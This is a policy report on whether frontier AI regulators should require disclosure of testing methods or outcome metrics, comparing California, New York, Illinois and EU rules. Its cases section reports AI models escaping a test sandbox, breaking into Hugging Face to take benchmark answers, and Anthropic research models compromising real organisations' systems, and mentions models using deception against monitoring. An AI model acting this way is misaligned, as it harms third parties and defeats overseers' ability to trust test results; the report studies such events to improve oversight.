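# Should AI Regulators Require Disclosure of Testing Methods or of Outcome Metrics?

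## What a regulator can ask an AI developer to disclose

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The developer, which is the company that trains the model, also tests it and knows far more about the results than any government does. Disclosure rules require the developer to share some of what it knows. California, the European Union and China already have such rules, though the required disclosures differ. A regulator can ask for method disclosure, which is an account of how the developer designed, ran, scored and interpreted its tests, in enough detail for an outsider to judge them. Or it can ask for outcome metrics, which are numbers meant to show how safe the model is.

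A regulator could ask the developer of Heron, an invented model released six months ago, for three kinds of disclosure. The first is a description of its tests, forty pages on who wrote the questions, how many attempts Heron got at each, which safeguards the testers switched off and how they graded the answers. The second is a table of scores, with lines such as "refused 97% of requests for help with weapons". The third is a log of incidents, which has four entries so far. The table and the log are short enough for an official to compare with a rival's in an afternoon. The description would take longer to use because it is long and someone has to understand it.

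### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do, though people use the term inconsistently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, uses the word to cover a model's potential impacts as well as its abilities. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some people use "AI evaluation" to mean only benchmarks.

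A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can test two models on the same tasks. Repeating a benchmark takes few resources, which explains much of its popularity. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency about its draft guidance, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

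In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model fail or cause harm. They change their approach as they learn what works, whereas a benchmark's inputs are fixed. Red-teamers also aren't representative of ordinary users, so their success rate can't be used to estimate how often the model fails or causes harm in normal use.

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, for instance by giving it tools, repeated attempts or extra training. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, places elicitation experiments at the design stage, before anyone writes the test code or starts the main run. The order matters because a model can score low on a dangerous skill either because it is weak or because the testers made too little effort, and no one can tell which from the score alone.

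In this report, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or a serious breach of safety. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Published definitions differ. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and use "hazard" for a faulty condition in a system that has not yet led to any event. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* limits "incident" to actual harm and counts any event that could plausibly lead to an incident as a hazard. Two honest developers asked for "all incidents" could therefore report different kinds of events.

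### Scores come from tests, incidents from the world

Benchmark results and incident counts are different kinds of information, although both are called outcome metrics and people who argue about "metrics" often treat them as the same thing.

A test score depends on the questions, the number of attempts and the grader that someone chose. The developer can produce the score before release, repeat the test later, and change the score by changing the test. An incident affects someone, and whether it occurs depends on who uses the model, for what purpose and behind which safeguards. A regulator learns of an incident only after it has happened.

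Neither number can replace the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap," meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. A regulator can't work out from Heron's 97% how many people will get help with a weapon, or from the four entries in its log what Heron could do for a determined attacker who hasn't tried yet.

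Incidents also have to be noticed before anyone can count them, so the count depends on how hard people look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. In September, Infosecurity Magazine reported, Anthropic added a fourth case that its first search had missed, then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more.

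### Three kinds of rule and four duties

Scholars of regulation sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the rules intervene. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes the planning, acting and output stages.

Prescriptive rules, also called technology-based rules, apply at the acting stage and specify the equipment or steps a firm must use. For Heron, such a rule might require a filter on every answer about pathogens. Performance-based rules set a measurable result, such as a refusal rate of at least 99% on a named list of requests, and let the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage. They require the firm to analyse its own risks, plan controls and keep records, but they don't specify the controls or the result. Food safety, pollution control and banking all have versions of them.

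Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, prefer management-based regulation for AI because AI's uses vary so much. A standard braking test still makes sense for a car whose brakes use AI, because brakes have a settled purpose. A general-purpose model doesn't, so it is much harder to decide what a uniform performance test should measure.

Method disclosure corresponds only loosely to management-based rules, and outcome metrics only loosely to performance-based ones. A duty to publish test scores doesn't require any particular result unless someone sets a pass mark. Without one, Heron's developer complies whether it reports 97% or 40%. Coglianese and Lazer classify disclosure rules by their purpose. If the aim is to inform the public, they regard disclosure as a goal that a regulator might achieve in several ways. If the aim is to make managers pay attention to the harm their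 firm does, they count disclosure as an elementary form of management-based regulation. Even a rule to publish accident rates would then count. They add that full management-based regimes go much further, requiring plans and procedures based on the information. Good results from planning rules in food factories would therefore be only indirect evidence for a law requiring an AI developer to describe its tests.

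The phrase "transparency about testing" hides a similar muddle, because it can refer to any of four duties:

- to test the model;
- to disclose how one tested it;
- to disclose the result;
- to let someone else check.

A law can impose any of these requirements without the others, and the gaps are easy to miss. If the law obliges Heron's developer to disclose its methods and results but not to test for biological risks, the developer can comply fully and truthfully by saying it ran no such test. If the law requires only the tests, the developer can run them and keep the results to itself.

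People often wrongly assume that a duty to disclose includes a duty to let someone check the disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, argues that transparency is often insufficient for accountability without some means of verification. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues) treats disclosure and auditing as separate instruments with separate drawbacks, and argues that even plain disclosure needs an agency with enough expertise to identify and verify the relevant information.

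Anthropic voluntarily took on both duties, disclosure and checking, in handling its break-ins. It made its disclosure in a July account. For the checking, it then signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, whom Anthropic permits to share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension. An auditor with legal powers would not need the developer's consent to continue.

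### In confidence or in public

Disclosures can also differ in who receives them. A developer can give a document to the regulator in confidence, publish it, or publish some parts and give the regulator the rest in confidence.

Bommasani and colleagues lean towards publication because, they argue, citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot harm from a technology, and governments have few staff to spare. But they think anyone who finds a specific vulnerability should first warn those who can fix it, and that developers can give commercially sensitive details to the government alone, provided it keeps them secure. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a middle course. Details of training runs would go only to government, while results of safety tests, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to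 independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires both public disclosure and reporting to the state. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says large developers must publish their safety framework but may redact proprietary or security-sensitive details. Reports of critical incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which releases only an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

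Confidentiality affects what people are willing to report. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, since a voluntary reporter who expects a fine will keep quiet. They treat whether to keep the reporter's name secret as a separate question. An agency can publish what happened on a flight without naming the pilot who reported it.

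Of Heron's three documents, the description of tests is the riskiest to publish. A full description might contain the exact wording that got past Heron's safeguards, which others could reuse. It might also contain the test questions, and if those leak into a later model's training data, they inflate that model's scores. A table of scores carries little of this risk. A legislator who insists that everything be public may therefore end up with mostly scores, without having decided that scores were better.

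### Cases that strain the definitions

Heron's 97% may be a benchmark result, meaning that the developer put 1,000 fixed requests to the model and counted 970 refusals. The figure could equally have come from red-teaming, which would make it much harder to interpret. Suppose Heron has one weakness, a trick that works every time, and refuses everything else. Over 1,000 attempts, testers who try the trick once, note it and move on will report 99.9% refusals, while testers who try it in 300 different wordings will report 70% for the same model.

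An attack success rate is a test result and an outcome metric, but it becomes a benchmark result only if someone freezes the attempts into a set that others can reuse. Until then, its meaning depends on the method. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test's value as evidence depends on how differently it would turn out for a safe model and an unsafe one. The attack success rate is a poor guide to that difference, because an attack that succeeds on both kinds of model doesn't help distinguish them.

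A test can also cause an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment during a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. To measure the models' maximum ability, the testers had reduced their tendency to refuse and left off the filters used on the public versions. The models found an unknown flaw in the software between them and the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the benchmark's solutions from a live database. This was an incident by any of the definitions above. It also made the score unreliable, since a model with the answers can pass without the skill, but a regulator who saw only the table might have seen an excellent result.

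Near misses during testing need to be distinguished from incidents and hazards. In one of Anthropic's cases, a misconfiguration had left the test machine online, and a research model scanned roughly 9,000 real targets, compromised one company's application, concluded that the company was real and stopped. This was an incident because the model had already broken into the application when it stopped. If it had stopped after the scan, "near miss" would have been about right. If the machine had been online but the model had never contacted outside systems, Wei and Heim would call that a hazard. A developer required to report only incidents could omit the near miss and the hazard, though either would have exposed the same faulty setup before anyone was harmed.

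Legislators have also had to distinguish test results from incidents. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists, among critical safety incidents, a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, but only outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The exception is sensible, since otherwise every successful test for deception would count as a critical safety incident. The same behaviour can therefore be reported as a test result or as an incident, depending on whether it occurred in such an evaluation.

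### Gaming, auditability and reduction of harm

A regulator choosing among these documents should consider gaming, auditability and reduction of harm. Gaming means improving what the regulator sees without improving the safety it is meant to show, as Heron's developer would if it trained the model to recognise the wording of a known test. Auditability is how far an outsider can check a disclosure against evidence that the firm does not control. Reduction of harm is whether the rule leads to fewer people getting hurt or fewer serious breaches. Evidence on this last criterion is limited for AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little systematic data on how common or severe AI-related harms are for most risks. Industries that have been subject to disclosure and planning rules for decades have longer records of accidents, illness and pollution.

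## What laws on frontier AI ask for now

As of December 2026, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act are the two major laws on frontier AI that bind Western developers. New York's and Illinois's laws begin to apply on 1 January 2027, and the United States has no federal equivalent. None of the four laws sets a score that a model must reach. They differ in how much a developer has to explain, who can read the explanation and whether anyone may check it.

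### California: a published plan and a summary

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that trained an equally capable model with less computation could fall outside the law. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

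A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, several of which concern testing: how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it uses third parties to assess risk, and how it reviews the assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

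"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A developer could therefore omit ordinary fraud, or harm to one user at a time, from its framework.

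The second public document is a transparency report, due by the time a new model is released. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. SB 53 therefore requires disclosure of both methods and results, but only in summary. The developer of Heron could probably comply in two paragraphs, stating that it tested for help with biological weapons, that Heron stayed below the threshold in its framework, and that one outside laboratory took part. The law does not require it to state how many attempts Heron got or which safeguards the testers switched off. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures.

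SB 53 also doesn't list any tests that a developer must run. But a large developer must comply with its own framework or face a penalty, so if the framework promises a biological test before every release, the developer has to run one. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the promises vague, although outsiders can read the framework and complain.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that developers often run more advanced models in-house than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Under a separate requirement in SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are confidential and due every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

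Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which the California Legislature capped at $1 million per violation. For a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold, the cap is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that section. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers that redact what they publish must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

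### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the fullest account of the thinking behind SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. Bommasani and colleagues (2025) first set out this approach.

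On this reasoning, SB 53's lack of standards matters less, because the law is partly meant to find out what later standards should be. But if the disclosures contain too little detail to learn from, the law won't serve that purpose. Singer and colleagues say that California, in implementing the law, still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be.

The law is also much stronger on trust than on verification. It doesn't require a developer to admit an auditor or an inspector, or to let anyone repeat a test. The state has to rely on indirect means, chiefly the ban on misleading statements and protection for whistleblowers. The whistleblower rules protect employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law. An employee who knows that the biological test was a sham can tell the attorney general, but the state has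 to wait for that employee to come forward. Singer and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and to make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. (One member of their writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.)

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment that rewrote it in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states as using the same core template. Long passages of the texts are identical, including the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million.

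The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's law requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. A court might treat that difference in wording as meaningful. The New York law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, with power to write rules. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency, so New York could require a fuller account of testing without a new statute. Penalties under the law reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

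Illinois has the same penalty caps, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Its main addition is an outside audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call a significant step beyond the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, when the duty to publish a framework also begins. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of the published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of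 the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor judges whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, and assesses the developer's internal controls. An auditor who found that Heron's developer had run every test it promised would have no duty to say whether the tests were good. In a smaller change that could help outsiders, the Illinois General Assembly also required developers to provide their summaries of assessments and results in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims".

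### The European Union: a duty to test

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers more models than the state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. Developers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover ($300 million for a developer with revenue of $10 billion) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

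Article 55 of the Act imposes a duty to test, which the American states leave to the developer's own framework. A developer must evaluate its model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing, including red-teaming. An annex requires the documentation to describe the evaluation strategies and results in detail, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. It must also describe in detail any internal or external red-teaming.

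This is closer to the forty-page description of Heron's tests than anything in the state laws, but the public can't read it. The developer keeps the documentation up to date and provides it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. Signing is voluntary. A developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't must show this by other adequate means. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to write a framework, much as California does, and to give the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report covers how the developer identified and analysed the systemic risks, what its evaluations found and why it considers the remaining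 risk acceptable. It must include random samples of inputs and outputs from the evaluations so that officials can interpret the results themselves. For example, an official who read 30 of Heron's answers on pathogens could check whether those counted as refusals had been classified correctly.

The Code also calls for independent external evaluators, except where the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or where the developer looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Act itself goes further by letting the Commission evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can also demand access to the model for this purpose. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois have no such provision. However, the Code's signatories have to publish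 only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Journalists may therefore learn more from Californian filings than from European ones, though officials may learn more from the European filings.

### What counts as an incident

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with approaches abroad, finds broad agreement on the outlines of frontier AI rules but disagreement on key definitions and scope. Incidents are a good example. The three American states share one definition. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

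- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

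The bar for reporting is very high. If someone stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless it led to an injury or catastrophic harm. Only the item on deception can cover a near miss. It is also the only item that might cover the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, which injured no one.

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is much broader. It includes any event that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Suppose one of the four entries in the Heron log concerns a man who died after following Heron's advice on mixing medicines. The developer would have to report his death in the EU but not in California,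 because Heron was under control, no one had tampered with its weights and the harm was nowhere near catastrophic.

Deadlines for reporting incidents also vary. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the Code sets limits for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

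The California and New York incident reporting forms have only four items: the date, why the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The laws don't require the developer to explain the cause or what it has fixed. New York and Illinois follow California in keeping the reports confidential and releasing only annual anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The summaries can't be used to compare developers' incident counts.

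General American law fills few of these gaps. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. But they note that a company may have no clear duty to tell the public about alarming behaviour it finds during testing if there has been no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

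### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed federal rules for frontier AI, but none of their bills is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses.

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that resembles Illinois's law, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it calls for model cards (short public documents about a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. Its sponsors wanted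 uniform standards in place of differing state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier draft by Trahan and Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, which now competes with the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act still sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. These proposals would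 do more to add outside checks, and the power to act on them, than to expand what developers must disclose.

State lawmakers have planned for a possible federal law. California may let developers satisfy its incident rules by complying with federal ones that are at least equivalent. The Illinois General Assembly included a similar provision covering its whole Act, but it applies only if the federal law also requires independent audits.

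### The four kinds of duty compared

| Jurisdiction | Methods | Test results | Incidents | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (since January 2026) | Published framework; published summary of risk assessments | Published summary | 15 days, in confidence | None required; developer states how far outside evaluators took part |
| New York (from January 2027) | As California, but framework "in detail" | Published summary | 72 hours, in confidence | None required; developer states how far outside evaluators took part |
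| Illinois (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | As California | Published summary, machine-readable | 72 hours, in confidence | Annual independent audit of compliance |
| European Union (since August 2025) | Detailed description for officials on request; under the Code, a report on each model | In the same documents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Commission may evaluate the model; Code adds external evaluators, with exceptions |

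All four laws focus more on methods than on outcome metrics. They require developers to explain how they manage and assess risk, and they treat results as part of that explanation, but they set no common benchmark or pass mark. The American states mostly require an account of the developer's general approach, which may reveal little about any particular test. Only the EU requires enough detail for someone outside the company to judge the testing itself, and only officials receive it.

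## What a disclosure of testing methods contains

A forty-page report on Heron's tests could still omit a fact that readers need. Suppose the developer reports that Heron scored 41% on questions about laboratory work with viruses, and concludes that it can't help anyone build a biological weapon. To judge that conclusion, an outsider would want to know which version of Heron the developer tested, how many tries it got at each question, and what score would have led to the opposite conclusion. A full disclosure covers about ten such items, and each omission makes a particular mistake possible.

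Most of the items in a disclosure of testing methods appear in STREAM, a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological risks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for meeting the fuller version. The points measure only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a perfect description of a useless test, though readers could then see that the test was useless.

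### What the developer tested

A disclosure should identify the threat the test covers. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to name the type of attacker, the route to harm and the ability that would make the model dangerous. Their sample text describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. A test built around that group is weak evidence of how much the model would help a trained virologist, who would need help with different steps. A reader who doesn't know which attacker the test assumes may think a reassuring result for one applies to the other. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes current assessments as frequently opaque and argues that comparisons between systems would be more meaningful if assessments specified which attackers they model.

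A sample question also helps readers understand what a test measures. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three developers' reports with the STREAM reporting standard. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps.

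The model version matters because developers often test early snapshots and then continue training. If the released Heron is more capable than the tested one, the 41% is already out of date when it is published. STREAM requires the developer to say whether the two versions are identical and, for full credit, to estimate any difference. For models used in-house, IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a common report format that covers the safeguards and the remaining risk.

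A disclosure also states whether the model's safeguards were on during testing. If they were, a low score on a biology test may mean that Heron lacks the knowledge or only that it declined to answer, and an attacker who gets past the refusals could obtain any knowledge it has. McCaslin and colleagues say developers should ideally test with safeguards both on and off. Switching them off doesn't always produce the higher score, though. In two chemical and biological tests, OpenAI's o1 did better with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removed its refusals also made it less capable.

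### How hard the testers tried

Without an account of elicitation, a reader can blame a low score on the model when the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out its abilities. Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and a model may reach the cap before it finishes a long task. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular, concludes that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in hacking. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it on less than 30 million tokens, so a tester with a cap of 10 million would have reported a score of zero. Larger budgets also helped on software engineering tasks, where success rates rose by about 25% when the budget went from one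 million tokens to ten million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

Testers' effort can also make a score too high. If they keep adjusting their instructions until Heron does well on a set of questions, and then report its score on those questions, they have partly measured their own adjustments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the EU, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for the final run and recording every setting the testers tried and discarded.

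The number of attempts deserves a line of its own, because it can turn a small number into a large one. Suppose Heron gives a usable answer to a dangerous request in 5% of single attempts. Each attempt then fails with probability 0.95. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 50 in a row all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

So Heron succeeds at least once in about 92% of sets of 50 attempts. The developer could truthfully report 5% or 92% for the same model, and a reader who saw only the 5% might think a persistent attacker would probably fail. The single-attempt rate would have to fall to about 0.1% to bring the 50-attempt rate down to 5%. A hundred attempts are too few to establish a rate that low, since even zero successes would only set an upper limit on the true rate.

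The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which often isn't true. If the 5% is an average over 100 different requests, Heron might succeed every time on five of them and never on the other 95. Fifty attempts at each request would then still succeed on only 5% of the requests. A report therefore needs to include the results for each request, or at least their spread, as well as the average.

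The danger also depends on whether the attacker can tell which answer is right. Someone looking for a software flaw can try all 50 answers and see which one works. A novice trying to grow a virus may be unable to tell the one good protocol from the 49 bad ones, in which case the 92% overstates the danger.

### What the score means

A score is less exact than readers tend to assume. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its 95% confidence interval, a range for how it would do on other questions of the same kind, runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better. Heron's 97% refusal rate would have an interval of about 96% to 98% if it came from 1,000 requests, and about 92% to 99% if it came from 100. Neither interval accounts for the possibility that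 the developer chose the wrong requests. NIST's *New Report* also warns that common ways of analysing benchmark results may not quantify uncertainty accurately.

Developers often use another model to grade the answers. An automated grader that looks for the words "I can't help with that" would count an answer as a refusal even if the next sentence gave the instructions requested. A grader can also reject a correct answer because it uses unfamiliar units. McCaslin and colleagues also cite evidence that automated graders favour models from their own family. Developers can check for these errors by having people grade a sample of the same answers and publishing how often they agree with the grader. In STREAM's sample text, three microbiologists re-grade a random 10% of the answers.

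The question format can hide a real change. The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of laboratory problems. In the version OpenAI used for its report on o3, the model picks one right answer from a list. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on the harder version it recommends, where the model must identify every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% on that version and o1 scored 35%.

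Even a precise, correctly marked score needs a comparison. Heron's 41% is alarming if experts get 20% on the same questions and reassuring if they get 80%. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. The disclosure also needs to cover how the experts were tested, because experts who were rushed or badly paid will score lower and make the model look more dangerous than it is.

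### What would have changed the decision

A test can inform a decision to release a model only if some result would have counted against release. STREAM calls this a falsification condition. In its sample text, a developer and an outside body agree before testing that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill in solving laboratory problems. A higher score would call for more tests. Without a threshold set in advance, Heron's developer could find either 41% or 71% acceptable.

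None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined stated such a condition concretely. Reed and colleagues concede that some developers weigh all the evidence together, which is hard to reduce to a rule beforehand, so they ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk. That seems a fair compromise, because a developer that has thought hard enough about its test can describe at least one worrying result in advance.

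Finally, a disclosure should list the tests that the developer ran but did not report. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the developer runs 20 independent tests, the model has a 64% chance of passing at least one, and the developer can publish only that result. The disclosure could include every item above for the published test and still mislead the reader. STREAM asks for results under alternative conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, and for a brief description of other important evidence, but none of its 28 criteria requires a complete list of tests. Outside evaluators can fill some of the gap by publishing their own results, as SecureBio has done for some of its assessments.

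### Red-teaming needs other details

The standards are weaker on red-teaming. McCaslin and colleagues warn that STREAM isn't sufficient for it, and the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves it out. A useful red-teaming report would include at least who the testers were, how many hours they spent, what access they had and why they stopped.

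A report that no tester obtained a working protocol from Heron means little if the testers couldn't have recognised one. Their skills should at least match those of the attacker in the stated threat. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose any relationship with the developer, so readers can allow for bias.

Reporting the hours spent on testing helps readers judge a negative result, because finding nothing after weeks of work is better evidence than finding nothing in an afternoon. STREAM's sample text reports that an internal team spent six weeks and 240 person-hours developing its attacks, including 47 ways of prompting a model to bypass its restrictions, plus 12 hours on one test where the model often refused. Outside testers often get little time. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding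 External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They argue that testers with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious weaknesses.

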